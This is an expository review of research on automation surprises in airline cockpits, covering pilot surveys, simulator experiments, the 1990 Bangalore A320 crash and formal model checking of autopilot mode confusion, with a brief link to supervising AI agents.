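# Automation surprises: how well supervisors can tell what a system is doing and what it will do next

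## The supervisor's questions and the three levels of situation awareness

An automation surprise happens when an automated system behaves differently from what its supervisor expected. Researchers began to study these surprises in airline cockpits in the 1980s, when airlines bought aircraft that computers could fly for most of a trip. People who supervise AI agents (AI systems that pursue a goal by choosing and carrying out many actions in sequence themselves) now run into them too.

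Earl Wiener (1993), in *Intervention Strategies for the Management of Human Error*, reprinted a pilot's account of a mild automation surprise. On the approach to Atlanta, the autopilot was following the radio beam that leads to the runway. The captain turned a knob to preset a heading and unknowingly pushed it in, which switched the autopilot to holding the aircraft's present heading. The aircraft drifted towards the approach path of the parallel runway, and neither pilot noticed until it failed to start down the glide path.

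Automation can surprise a crew by failing to act as well as by acting. David Woods and Nadine Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, include the example of an aircraft that flies past the point where it should have begun to descend. In their account, the problem starts well before the surprise, when a wrong input, or a change that nobody directly commanded, leaves the crew with a mistaken belief about what the automation will do. Crews seldom discover the mistake by reading the displays. They usually discover it when the aircraft behaves oddly, and by then they may have little time left to recover.

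According to Woods and Sarter, the risk of an automation surprise is highest when the automation acts without an instruction immediately beforehand, the user's mental model (beliefs about how the system works) is incomplete, and the system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. The Atlanta crew did give an instruction, though by accident, but feedback was the larger problem. The bar on the display that guides the pilot's bank stayed centred throughout because the aircraft was holding its heading perfectly, and a small drift was not visible at the map scale the crew had chosen.

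### From flying to supervising

Supervisory control means directing a process by setting goals for automation, watching it, and intervening when needed, instead of controlling the process by hand. *In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024) calls this being "on the loop". A driver changing gears in city traffic is in the loop, and a person asleep while a timer starts the coffee maker is out of it. Someone supervising the coffee maker overnight would be on the loop and would have to stay awake. That person would need an indicator of the machine's current state, and would also have to know the order of its states, when it should move from one to the next, and what might stop it.

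Pilots' work changed in much the same way. In *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, Wiener found that the new cockpits required less physical work and more planning, monitoring and choosing among alternatives.

Most of that supervision concerns the flight management system, the set of computers that plans a flight, navigates and steers the aircraft along its path. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe two main ways of instructing it. For long-term instructions, pilots type a route with its altitudes and speeds into a keyboard unit, and the system then works through the targets one after another without further input. When air traffic control suddenly wants a turn or a different altitude, pilots use a panel of knobs and buttons to set a single target and select a mode for reaching it.

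A mode is a configuration of the automation that determines how it responds to inputs and which targets it follows. One mode holds a heading, another climbs or descends at a chosen vertical speed, and another follows the whole programmed descent. Several modes run at once because the aircraft needs one for its vertical path, one for its horizontal path and usually one for engine thrust. An active mode is controlling the aircraft now, while an armed mode will take over automatically once some condition is met. At Atlanta, the mode that tracked the runway beam was active, and the autopilot was armed to follow the glide path down. Pushing a knob once replaced the tracking mode and disarmed the glide path descent.

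Pilots learn all this from the flight mode annunciator, a small strip of abbreviations on the main flight display. In the Atlanta case, the only evidence was a change from "LOC TRK" to "HDG HLD".

An autopilot can change modes without a command from the pilots. It switches from climbing to holding altitude when the aircraft reaches the altitude the crew selected, and it may leave a mode that is taking the aircraft towards an unsafe speed. Sarter and Woods argued that these indirect mode changes made the older idea of mode error too narrow. A word processor user who has lost track of the mode does no harm until the next keystroke, but a flight management system keeps operating for hours, so a supervisor who has lost track of its mode can make an error by doing nothing. Sarter and Woods proposed the term mode awareness for the supervisor's ability to track and anticipate what the automation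 does.

### Wiener's questions

Wiener (1989), *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, reports a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. It describes pilots who were enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how automation affected workload, errors and their ability to manage the flight. (A "glass cockpit" has computer screens in place of dials.) Later writers usually trace to this report the three questions that pilots in such cockpits were said to ask most: what is it doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next?

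Sources differ on how the questions are worded and where they first appeared. Sarter and Woods, crediting the 1989 report, give the middle question once as "Why did it do that?" and elsewhere in the same volume as "why is it doing that?" *Autopilot Tutor*, by Sherry, Feary and colleagues, puts the "next" question before the "why" question and cites a Wiener publication of 1988. *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, cites a different 1989 report, by Wiener and Curry, and lists four questions, including "how did I get here". All of them name Wiener, but the year and exact wording of the first appearance are not certain.

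The tense of the "why" question matters, though the order of the questions hardly does. "Why is it doing that?" is about a reason that holds now, such as a target the autopilot is still pursuing. "Why did it do that?" is about a past cause, so it is close to the question that Sarter and Woods added to Wiener's three: "how in the world did we get into that mode?"

Sarter and Woods had in mind the fatal crash of an airliner at Bangalore in 1990. The autopilot was in a mode called open descent, in which the engines go to idle, the aircraft keeps its speed by lowering the nose, and any altitude limits programmed earlier do not apply. By their account, a pilot could enter this mode in at least three ways. Two involved pulling a knob. The third was to select a lower altitude while the aircraft was already levelling off at the previous one, and this indirect route contributed to the crash. They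 infer that the pilot did not realise the aircraft was within 200 feet of its earlier target, expected no change of mode, and so did not look for one. The crew discovered the mode ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle. The pilot's beliefs are a reconstruction, but the design did allow the same turn of a knob to have two quite different results.

Under the Flight Safety Foundation's training guidance, pilots ask what they told the aircraft to do, whether it is doing that, and what they planned for it to do next. These questions help pilots notice when the aircraft is not following their instructions, but they help less when it is following an instruction that the pilots do not know they gave.

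### Endsley's three levels

Situation awareness is the aviation term for knowing what is going on. The engineer Mica Endsley divided it into three levels in work published between the late 1980s and 1995. Level 1 is perception of the relevant facts, level 2 is comprehension of what they mean, and level 3 is projection of what will happen.

Wiener's questions fit these levels fairly well. Answering "What is it doing?" takes perception and comprehension, since a pilot has to read the annunciator and know what the abbreviation means for the aircraft's behaviour. "Why is it doing that?" takes comprehension, including some idea of the targets and limits behind the behaviour. "What will it do next?" takes projection. "How did we get into that mode?" is about the past, and Endsley's scheme has no separate level for it, though the answer often supplies the comprehension that was missing. *Modes in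 Supervisory Control Systems*, a paper on cockpit modes, makes nearly the same division when it traces mode problems to misidentifying the current mode, failing to understand how it behaves, and difficulty in predicting.

A supervisor can pass one level and fail the next. The Atlanta crew failed at level 1 because nobody noticed that the letters had changed.

An autopilot that Sherry and colleagues analysed illustrates a failure at level 2. An aircraft climbing to 6,000 feet has begun to level off, and the pilot turns the vertical speed wheel to make the rest of the climb gentler. Earlier in the climb, turning the wheel would have told the autopilot to climb to 6,000 feet at the selected rate. During the level-off, it cancels the altitude capture, and the aircraft will fly on through 6,000 feet. The annunciator shows the same thrust and vertical speed labels in both cases, so the pilot can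 read it correctly and still be wrong about what the aircraft is doing. The Flight Safety Foundation (1989) had observed more generally that, with the new cockpit screens, information can easily pass from machine to crew without the crew understanding it.

Level 3 can fail even when the other two levels are sound. A Boeing 737-300 pilot may see that the autopilot is in vertical speed mode and know that it will climb at the selected rate. If that rate is too steep, the airspeed falls out of its target range and the autopilot reverts to a different mode, which can change the rate of climb dramatically with no action by the crew. To foresee this, the pilot has to know what triggers the reversion and notice that the trigger is about to occur. Whether a system is predictable therefore depends partly on who is predicting. Barshi and colleagues make this point about the 737 MAX. Its designers could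 predict the trim's behavior completely, but that behavior would have looked non-deterministic to a pilot who could not tell which system was moving the trim.

The levels do not always come in order. An annunciator hardly changes for much of a flight, so pilots don't watch it continuously. Sarter and Woods point out that pilots have to predict when a change is due so that they look at the right indication in time. Projection then comes before perception, and a pilot with a poor forecast will miss the evidence that could have corrected it. Projection can also occur without comprehension. Sarter and Woods watched trainees work the system by "recipes", which gave the right result in standard situations, but the trainees could not explain why.

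A larger mismatch is that Endsley defined her levels for a whole situation, which for a pilot includes terrain, weather, traffic, fuel and the other person in the cockpit, while Wiener's questions concern only the automation. A crew could answer all of them correctly and still not notice that the autopilot, as instructed, was flying towards a mountain. But a crew that misunderstands the automation tends to misunderstand the wider situation too. Barshi recounts that Korean Air Lines flight 007, shot down in 1983, had probably strayed off course partly because its pilots did not recognise that the autopilot had stayed in heading mode and never switched to navigation mode. As a result, they were also wrong about where they were.

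### Seeing what it does and making it stop

By 1998 Woods and Sarter had added more remarks from pilots to the list. Some were still requests for information, but others were complaints, such as "How do I stop this machine from doing this?" and "I know there is some way to get it to do what I want."

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, and Woods distinguish two things a supervisor needs, observability and redirection. Observability is how easily a supervisor can tell from a system's feedback what the system is doing and will do next. Redirection is the supervisor's ability to change that behaviour quickly and without taking over the whole job. Wiener's three questions and Endsley's levels all concern observability, so a supervisor could score perfectly on both and still be unable to redirect the system.

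Sarter and Woods collected a case that comes close to this. During a final approach, with the autopilot locked on to the runway beam and the glide path, air traffic control suddenly told a crew to hold altitude and turn left by 90 degrees. The pilots knew that the aircraft was in approach mode and that they had to get it out of that mode. They tried the altitude hold mode and then the heading mode, but neither would engage. They finally switched off all the automatic flight systems. That worked, and it was a form of control, but they then had to do all the flying themselves at low altitude and under time pressure.

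In practice the two abilities depend on each other. In the autopilot that Sherry and colleagues describe, the pilot redirects the aircraft with the vertical speed wheel, but the wheel's effect depends on a state that he has to observe first. If he misreads that state, his correction sends the aircraft somewhere he did not intend. Dekker and Woods describe some automation as "strong, silent, and wrong", and Barshi concludes that designers of strong automation should at least keep it from being silent, since nobody can rule out every way it could be wrong. However good the controls are, a supervisor who gets no signal from the automation does not know that it is time to intervene.

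## Pilot surveys and simulator experiments, 1986 to 1995

In 1986 and again in 1987, Wiener asked volunteer Boeing 757 pilots how much they agreed with statements about their aircraft. Sarter and Woods reprinted two of the charts and report that about 55% of the pilots with more than a year on the 757 agreed that its automation still surprised them. About 20% agreed that the flight management system still had modes and features they did not understand.

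Those figures mean that at least a third of these pilots reported surprises but did not agree that there was anything they did not understand. Perhaps the automation could surprise a pilot who understood it well, or perhaps some pilots understood less than they thought. The ratings are not enough to decide between these explanations, because they do not show what the surprises were.

### What surprised 737 pilots

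Sarter and Woods therefore asked pilots to describe as many surprises as they could remember. They sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. The pilots also rated Wiener's two statements, reworded for the 737.

About two thirds of the 737 pilots agreed that the automation still surprised them, and about 45% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Sarter and Woods treat these results as replicating Wiener's, although the 45% is more than double his figure. Most of the pilots had fewer than 1,200 hours on the aircraft, which may explain some of the difference. Earlier experience with computerised cockpits seems to have helped, since 42% of the 19 pilots who had it were still surprised, compared with 72% of the 104 who came from older cockpits.

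Only 15% of the pilots replied, and those with an incident to report were probably the most likely to do so. The incident counts therefore help identify what went wrong but are not a reliable measure of how often it happened.

| What the pilots described | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vertical navigation: how the system calculates and flies its path | 38 |
| Vertical navigation: switching between the programmed descent and modes set on the panel | 11 |
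| Vertical navigation: the "speed descent" mode | 8 |
| Vertical navigation: being unable to leave approach mode | 6 |
| Keyboard entries that the system rejected | 54 |
| Mode changes that the crew did not command | 28 |
| Rarely used modes and features | 14 |
| Odd or abrupt steering guidance on the main display | 11 |
| Losing track of which target was active | 10 |
| Too many ways of doing the same task | 10 |
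| Changes on one keyboard page that did not carry over to another | 9 |
| Effects of partial failures | 3 |

Rejected keyboard entries were mostly a different kind of problem, because the pilots knew at once that something was wrong. The airline was flying three slightly different versions of the software, and an entry that worked in one aircraft produced an error message in another. This delayed crews and sometimes led them to miss an altitude limit.

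Vertical navigation is the mode that flies the programmed descent. In 25 of the 38 reports about its logic, pilots wrote that they could not picture the path the system had calculated, so they sometimes could not anticipate what the aircraft would do or understand afterwards what it had done.

One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000. They did so without changing the cruise altitude they had typed into the system. When the aircraft reached the top of descent, the point on the display where it should have started down, it stayed level, even though the autopilot, the vertical navigation mode and the autothrottle (which sets engine thrust) were all on. Its speed fell from 280 knots to 190 before the pilots worked out the reason and started the descent. By then the aircraft was well above its calculated path, and it descended at 6,000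 feet a minute as the system tried to rejoin the path. The airspeed rose to the maximum limit, and the descent set off an alert at air traffic control.

So a single omission surprised the crew twice, first when the automation failed to act and then when it acted much more forcefully than they expected. Nine pilots reported a missed descent of this sort. The aircraft also stays at its cruising height if the pilots forget to select a lower altitude on the panel of knobs, because the programmed descent cannot go below the selected altitude. A pilot who sees the aircraft flying level past the descent point cannot tell from that alone which mistake caused it.

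Some surprises came from reasonable assumptions about how the system handled its data. A pilot might reduce the cruise speed on one page of the keyboard unit and expect the system to update the descent page to match. It did not, so if the unchanged descent speed was higher, the aircraft sped up at the top of descent when the pilot expected it to slow down.

To check the written reports against behaviour, Sarter and Woods watched ten crews during 15 simulator sessions of their training for the 737-300. Early on, the trainees struggled with basics such as how to format an entry or which page an item was stored on. In the later sessions, their errors and questions were about how the parts of the system affected one another, which was also the main theme of the experienced pilots' reports.

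### The simulator experiment

Sarter and Woods then tested 20 airline pilots, one at a time, on a simulated flight of about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 with passengers and averaged about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits. The other six were finishing their training. The simulator was a part-task trainer, a fixed cockpit for teaching the flight management system. An instructor in the other seat played the second pilot and air traffic control, while an observer behind them introduced failures and recorded what the pilot did and said.

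The researchers built the flight around problems pilots had reported. Some probes were tasks, such as joining a given course, and others were failures. In quiet moments, without stopping the simulation, the researchers also asked pilots what they would do or what the aircraft would do next.

Fewer than six pilots had any difficulty with the routine tasks of changing a route, flying a holding pattern or setting up an approach. The pilots did much worse on rare events.

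Just before takeoff, the researchers asked each pilot how to abort at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. The answer depends on a mode change that the pilot does not command. At the start of the takeoff, the pilot moves the thrust levers forward and presses a button, and the autothrottle then drives the levers to takeoff thrust. The display shows "N1", the name of the engine fan speed that the autothrottle targets. The autothrottle stays in this mode until 64 knots, then changes to "THR HOLD" (throttle hold), in which it leaves the levers where they are and the pilot can move them freely.

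At 40 knots, the autothrottle is still in N1 mode and its target is still takeoff thrust. If the pilot pulls the thrust levers back to stop the aircraft but does nothing else, the autothrottle pushes them forward again. The pilot has to disconnect it to prevent this. Above 64 knots, pulling the levers back is enough.

Sixteen of the 20 pilots described pulling the levers back, using reverse thrust and braking, but did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle. When the researchers asked about it directly, three of the 16 realised that they had missed a step, and two said they would hold the levers back by hand to be safe. Of the four who gave the right answer at once, one thought the disconnection was only standard procedure and did not know what would happen if the autothrottle stayed connected.

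The pilots were answering a question and did not have to stop the aircraft. A pilot who felt the levers moving forward might well hold them or switch the autothrottle off. But Sarter and Woods doubted that a pilot who did not understand the autothrottle would foresee any need to step in, and the delay would matter on a runway.

### Failures of comprehension and failures of projection

Sarter and Woods counted 13 of the 20 pilots as not understanding how the autothrottle controls thrust during takeoff. That is a failure of comprehension, the second of Endsley's levels. On other questions, only nine pilots knew how the system holds its target speed when it follows a calculated descent path, and only eight knew how it does so in a speed descent. A pilot who does not know this has little basis for judging whether a drop of the nose or a change in thrust is normal.

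Projection, the third level, was often worse. The researchers asked pilots which mode labels would appear as the aircraft accelerated for takeoff. Five pilots named both of the main ones, N1 and THR HOLD, twelve named only one, and three named neither. Only one of the 20 predicted the whole sequence. The labels are meant to help pilots check that the takeoff is going as it should, which is hard without knowing which labels to expect. The test was severe, though, because some pilots might have recognised a wrong label on sight without being able to recite the right ones beforehand.

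Another question separated the two levels more clearly. A go-around mode (for breaking off a landing and climbing away) becomes available once the aircraft descends below 2,000 feet. Only five pilots knew this altitude. Eight others knew that the mode depended on reaching a certain altitude but could not remember which, so they could not have said when it would be available.

The three pilots who recalled the autothrottle step when prompted could explain how the autothrottle worked, but had not used that knowledge when they described the aborted takeoff. Sarter and Woods call this inert knowledge, a term from education research for facts that people can recite but do not use when they need them. Sarter and Woods had also seen it among the trainees, some of whom could describe the autothrottle during a normal takeoff but could not work out what it would do in an aborted one. *Behind Human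 Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) treats inert knowledge as a general factor in accidents, alongside faulty mental models and oversimplification.

A written examination would probably fail to detect inert knowledge, because the candidate can tell from the question which fact is relevant. The direct questions in the experiment may likewise have made some pilots look better prepared than they were. Sarter and Woods acknowledge, in discussing how to measure awareness, that asking people about a situation can prompt them to recall what they would not have thought of unaided.

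The pilots had more trouble with the approach. The researchers asked them how to get out of approach mode after the autopilot had locked on to the runway beam and the glide path, the situation in which the real crew ended up switching everything off. Three pilots knew all three ways to do it, and seven knew none. Another seven gave at least one method that would work and at least one that would not, such as pressing the approach button again or selecting a different vertical mode. If another aircraft had been in the way, these seven might have tried a method that didn't work first.

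During the same approach, the observer made the glide path signal fail at about 3,000 feet. The glide path pointer and steering bars vanished from the main display, while a warning flag appeared only on a standby instrument and the aircraft kept descending at its existing rate. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, though they were looking straight at the display. About half knew what the failure meant for the aircraft's behaviour. (The percentages for this question fit a group of 13, so perhaps not all 20 pilots answered it.)

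Experience helped with some of these problems. When asked what happens if a pilot selects too steep a climb in vertical speed mode, all six trainees and five of the 14 experienced pilots gave a wrong answer or none. Five trainees, but only two experienced pilots, at least once entered a new target and forgot to switch on a mode to achieve it. The experienced pilots still had trouble with the rare events, and some were surprised at themselves. "I never knew that I did not know this", one participant said afterwards.

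Sarter and Woods concluded that pilots tended to overestimate their understanding, because they had more numerous and more serious difficulties in the simulator than the surveys had suggested. Pilots could go for years without discovering a gap in their knowledge if they kept to a few familiar methods. When the programmed modes became confusing, they turned to the panel of knobs, which they thought of as a separate system. The conclusion that pilots overestimated their understanding is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the pilots in the simulator were not the ones who had answered the surveys.

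The experiment has other limits. The pilots were volunteers, and six trainees are too few for a firm comparison with any other group. The sessions were not filmed, so the results rest on notes one observer took at the time. The trainer had no motion and no outside view, and the researchers told pilots not to hurry. The experiment was therefore a better test of what pilots knew than of how they would have performed under pressure in a real cockpit. Pressure might have made their performance worse, while the moving thrust levers might have given them a useful clue.

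### The Bangalore crash

On 14 February 1990, an Indian Airlines Airbus A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore, killing 92 of the 146 people on board. Sarter and Woods used the accident to show how dangerous an indirect mode change can be. The official findings support the view that the mode change probably started the accident, but differ from Sarter and Woods's account on two important points.

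The pilot in the left seat was flying by hand, on the first of ten flights that he needed to qualify as captain. A check pilot in the right seat operated the panel. The autothrust system (Airbus's version of the autothrottle) still controlled the engines, and its behavior depended on the vertical mode. In vertical speed mode, it varied the thrust to hold the target speed. In open descent, it left the engines at idle, and the pilot had to hold the speed by following the steering bars of the flight director, which shows a pilot where to point the aircraft. A pilot who kept the nose higher than the bars indicated would lose speed.

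The US Federal Aviation Administration's case study *Airbus A320-231* sets out the sequence from the flight recorders. About 38 seconds before impact and 600 feet above the ground, the aircraft began to capture an altitude of 3,300 feet, which investigators believed the check pilot had selected earlier. Within about three seconds, the flying pilot asked for a descent rate of 700 feet a minute. Instead, the aircraft entered open descent and the engines went to idle.

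The Indian government thought the check pilot had most probably turned the altitude knob instead of the nearby vertical speed knob. He would then have selected an altitude of 700 feet above sea level, far below the runway. Because the aircraft was capturing an altitude at the time, this would have been the indirect route into open descent that Sarter and Woods described. In *Report on the Accident to Indian Airlines Airbus A320 Aircraft VT-EPN*, Bhat (1990), the judge who led the inquiry, discussed the wrong knob as one probability but concluded that nobody could identify the cause of the mode change. The flight recorder had not stored the selected altitude or the knob movements.

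The flying pilot had also asked the check pilot twice to set the panel to 6,000 feet, the altitude they would climb to if they broke off the landing. If the check pilot had done this, open descent could not have engaged, because the aircraft cannot enter that mode when it is below the selected altitude.

The recorders show that the pilot was flying by hand and that the aircraft was losing speed, from 132 knots to 106 in 26 seconds, while descending at only about 600 to 700 feet a minute for much of the time. About 24 seconds before impact, the check pilot remarked that they were in idle open descent. Sarter and Woods wrote instead that the automation made the aircraft descend at an excessive rate to hold its speed, and that the crew discovered the mode ten seconds before impact. They had relied on a magazine article from June 1990, and the inquiry's report did not reach the government until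 December.

Loss of mode awareness would explain nearly all of this accident if the crew had found out what mode they were in only ten seconds before impact, but they could answer the first of Wiener's questions with 24 seconds left. Pushing the thrust levers forward within about the next 15 seconds would have saved the aircraft. Bhat found that they spent this time trying to work out why the aircraft was in that mode. The flying pilot switched off his flight director, but the autothrust would have gone back to holding speed only if both flight directors were off, and the check pilot's stayed on. Neither man mentioned the airspeed. An automatic protection called for full thrust about seven seconds before impact, but the engines needed about eight seconds to reach it from idle.

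The crew asked why the aircraft was in that mode, but the urgent question was what would happen if it stayed there. At idle thrust on that flight path, the speed was bound to keep falling. The pilots' thinking can only be inferred from a voice recording, but the recording is consistent with a crew that had read the mode correctly and did not anticipate what it would do to the speed.

The cockpit did not make the danger obvious. The *Indian Airlines Accident Report* (2022) from India's Ministry of Civil Aviation, which reprints the inquiry's findings with the government's comments, records that no warning sounded when the autothrust brought the engines to idle on an approach. The display showed open descent in green, the same colour as high above the ground, where the mode is normal. An A320's thrust levers stay still while the autothrust changes the power, so the pilots could not see or feel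 from them that the engines were going to idle. They would have had to read the thrust off a separate display.

Feedback on speed was much better, and the inquiry called the low-speed display excellent. The government attributed the accident mainly to the crew's failure to watch it. But the inquiry still recommended replacing the vertical speed knob with a wheel, so that pilots would not confuse it with the altitude knob. Airbus changed the automation so that an aircraft that became too slow on final approach would go back to holding its speed.

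### Why the automation surprised pilots

Sarter and Woods's later work on the A320 suggests that these problems were not limited to the 737-300, an early computerised design, or to the one airline they had surveyed. In *Team play with a powerful and independent agent* (Sarter and Woods, 2000), pilots flew a full-mission simulation, which reproduces a complete flight with its ordinary duties and so avoids a main weakness of the part-task trainer. Mode errors and automation surprises still occurred on this more advanced aircraft. The journalist David Learmount reported that an international review led by the FAA also found that pilots too often had a limited understanding of what their automation could do and how it behaved, and that they differed widely about which modes suited which phase of a flight.

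The surveys, the experiment and the accidents support Woods and Sarter's explanation that automation surprises come from weak feedback, gaps in mental models and automation that acts without an immediate command.

Pilots need to predict what the automation will do on its own. The autothrottle, for example, changes modes at 64 knots without a command from the pilot. A pilot whose mental model has a gap makes the wrong prediction or does not think to make one. Good feedback could still correct the mistake in time, but the feedback in these cockpits was often a few changed letters or a pointer that had disappeared.

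Weak feedback also prevents pilots from learning. A crew that never finds out why the aircraft missed its descent cannot correct the belief that caused the surprise. The situations that expose a faulty belief are rare, so a pilot may meet one only once in several years. Sarter and Woods therefore wanted training to continue after pilots had qualified, with simulator practice in unusual situations, as well as displays that showed past and predicted behaviour. They also thought designers should reduce the number of modes where they could.

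Looking back over two decades of research in *Investigating Mode Errors on Automated Flight Decks*, Sarter (2008) again named poor feedback and inadequate mental models as main contributors. The third was now the complexity of the systems and how much their parts affect one another, which differs slightly from automation that acts without a command, though the two often occur together. The trouble with the leftover cruise altitude involved both, because an entry on one page governed behaviour much later in the flight and prevented a descent that the system should have begun by itself.

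The evidence for this explanation shows more clearly that these conditions occur together than how much each contributes. No study from this period gave one group of pilots better feedback or a simpler autopilot and then compared how often the automation surprised them. The survey asked pilots specifically for surprises and for modes they did not understand, so it was likely to collect cases with both. Researchers later used formal models to make the idea of a faulty mental model more precise, and others looked for causes in the psychology of surprise.

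## Modelling a surprise as a mismatch between system and mental model, 1995 to 2003

Sarter and Woods found gaps in pilots' knowledge by testing them on situations that other pilots had already reported, a method suited to known problems. From the mid-1990s, several computer scientists and engineers tried to find problems by examining the design itself. They expressed the autopilot's rules and the pilot's beliefs in the same mathematical form, so that a computer could search for situations where the two did not match.

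### Two state machines

They used state machines, which describe a system as a set of states and rules for moving between them. A state consists of whatever determines how the system will respond next, such as which mode is active and which is armed. A transition is a move from one state to another when an event occurs. The event may be a button press or something nobody commands, such as the aircraft nearing its selected altitude. The machine is deterministic if each combination of state and event leads to exactly one next state.

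A mental model can be a state machine too, usually a smaller one. Pilots can operate an autopilot without knowing every internal step, so a mental model that omits some steps is not necessarily faulty. In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) therefore looked only for omissions that could cause a surprise. He checked whether the two machines, starting together and receiving the same events, could reach a point where the pilot expects one thing and the autopilot is set to do another.

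In simple notation, let s be the state of the system and m the state of the mental model. When an event e occurs, each machine follows its own rule:

s′ = F(s, e) and m′ = G(m, e)

Let P(s) be what the system is set to do, and Q(m) what the supervisor expects it to do. The design contains a potential surprise if some sequence of events leads from the starting point to a pair (s, m) for which

P(s) ≠ Q(m)

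Computer scientists call a pair reachable if some sequence of events leads to it. Model checking finds the reachable pairs by brute force. The program takes the starting pair, applies every event that could occur there, notes each new pair, and does the same for those until it finds a mismatch or runs out of new pairs. If it finds a mismatch, it prints the events that led to it.

A test pilot in a simulator resembles an airline pilot far more closely than a few lines of logic do, but can fly only a small fraction of the possible sequences. Rushby defends the method by pointing to hardware design, where searching all of a simplified model has generally exposed more faults than testing part of the real system.

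### The MD-88 altitude deviation

Rushby tried the method on an incident that Everett Palmer, a NASA researcher, had reported in 1995. The incident was one of five altitude deviations in a study where 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators.

The crew had levelled off at 2,100 feet after a missed approach when air traffic control told them to climb to 5,000. The captain selected 5,000 feet, which armed the altitude capture, and chose vertical speed mode at about 2,000 feet a minute. Passing 4,000 feet, he switched to a mode that climbs at whatever rate keeps the airspeed constant. Three seconds later the autopilot began to level off, entering altitude capture mode, which flies a smooth curve onto the selected altitude. Entering that mode disarmed the capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet a minute.

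Turning the wheel during the level-off cancelled the capture, as it does in the autopilot that Sherry and colleagues analysed. The MD-88's autopilot switched to vertical speed mode with the capture no longer armed, so it would not stop the climb. As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He pressed altitude hold, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

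His explanation was wrong. The capture had armed, and the autopilot had already begun to carry it out when the wheel cancelled it. A pilot who concluded that the capture sometimes fails to arm would be no better at predicting what the autopilot would do next time.

Airline crews had similar trouble outside the simulator. Victor Riley, a human factors consultant writing in Aviation Today, reports that pilots of the MD-80, the family that includes the MD-88, overshot a number of altitudes this way when the aircraft first entered service. He describes the mechanism slightly differently from Palmer. Engineers might have thought the design sensible, he explains, because a mode that holds a rate of climb has no logical need for an altitude target, but to a pilot it makes no sense that adjusting the rate should erase that target.

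Rushby reduced the autopilot to two variables, the pitch mode (vertical speed, airspeed, altitude capture or altitude hold) and whether the capture is armed. He left out the actual altitudes and speeds because only the mode changes matter here.

The mental model has a single variable, whether the climb has a limit. The pilot sets the limit by arming the capture and believes it stays until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot removes it. Nothing changes in this model when the aircraft only gets close to the altitude.

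The real autopilot is set to level off if the capture is armed or altitude capture mode is active. The program checked whether the pilot's expectation matched this in every reachable state. In 0.24 seconds, it found a mismatch that occurs after three events.

| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed? | Autopilot set to level off? | Pilot expects it to level off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | No |
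| Pilot arms the capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the selected altitude | Altitude capture | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | **No** | **Yes** |

The predictions differ only in the last row, but the mismatch begins in the row above, where the autopilot has changed state and the mental model has not. Both states still imply that the aircraft will level off, so a pilot who judged by the aircraft's behaviour would find nothing wrong.

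The display showed the change. One window now read "ALT CAP", and the window for armed modes went blank. But the captain turned the wheel a tenth of a second later, so no display could have stopped him. A clearer one might have helped him catch the mistake in the roughly 15 seconds the aircraft must have needed to reach 5,000 feet.

### Repairing the design

Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist, and Palmer had already found the same trap by searching a formal description of the autopilot by hand for indirect mode changes. They proposed keeping the capture armed until the aircraft had reached its target altitude and was holding it. Turning the wheel during the level-off would then change how the aircraft climbed, but the aircraft would still stop climbing at 5,000 feet.

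When Rushby put this repair into his model, the program found a new mismatch. If the pilot arms the capture and then presses altitude hold to stay at the present height for a while, the repaired autopilot disarms the capture. The pilot still thinks it is armed and expects the next climb to end at the selected altitude. Leveson and Palmer had not reported this problem, although they had warned that their repair might conflict with other things the autopilot had to do.

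Rushby next made altitude hold suspend the capture instead of cancelling it. This change exposed another mismatch, which had been present in a different form from the start. In his model, a pilot can cancel an armed capture by pressing the capture button again. Once the level-off has begun, a second press disarms the capture but leaves the aircraft in altitude capture mode, so it levels off anyway. Rushby made the autopilot ignore the button during the level-off. The program then searched all seven reachable states and found no mismatch.

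The last repair prevents the surprise only for a pilot who knows that the button does nothing during a level-off. In Rushby's specification, the condition that makes the autopilot ignore the button also keeps the pilot's expectation from changing, so the two machines agree. A pilot who pressed the button and assumed that it had worked would still be surprised. Rushby chose this repair for simplicity, and he did not know whether his model matched the real autopilot.

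The exercise is more convincing as evidence of how hard such repairs are. The system had only a few states, yet a sensible change to one rule caused a surprise elsewhere that two experts had not reported.

Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl (2003), in *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods*, had a similar experience with a much fuller specification. They wanted to list every way of entering roll mode, a default mode that pilots never select directly and that becomes active when another mode turns off. They began with 19 known ways. The analysis showed that some of these had exceptions, for instance when a pilot pressed two switches at once, and found two more ways. None of the 21 was surprising in retrospect, but people familiar with the specification had been unable to produce the whole list, and a pilot is unlikely to do better in flight.

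### Deterministic but unpredictable

The pilot in Rushby's model had one rule wrong. Asaf Degani, a human factors researcher, argued that even a supervisor who knows all the rules can be unable to predict the machine.

*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, which Degani wrote with Alex Kirlik and Michael Shafto in 1995, traces mode problems to mistakes about the current mode, its behaviour and the next transition, which correspond to s, P and F in the notation above.

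In *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, Andre and Degani (1997) said that to anticipate a machine, a person needs an accurate model of its states and transitions, the ability to sense the events that trigger the transitions, and some way of keeping track of the current state.

Their example comes from Degani's own driving. On a rainy night, in slow traffic, he set the cruise control to 40 miles per hour. When the rain stopped and the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator to go at 60. He drove like this for about ten miles and forgot about the cruise control, which had no indicator to show it was on. At his exit he lifted his foot to let the car slow down on the ramp. The cruise control took over again when the speed fell just below 40. The jolt surprised him, and he lost control of the car as it entered an empty intersection.

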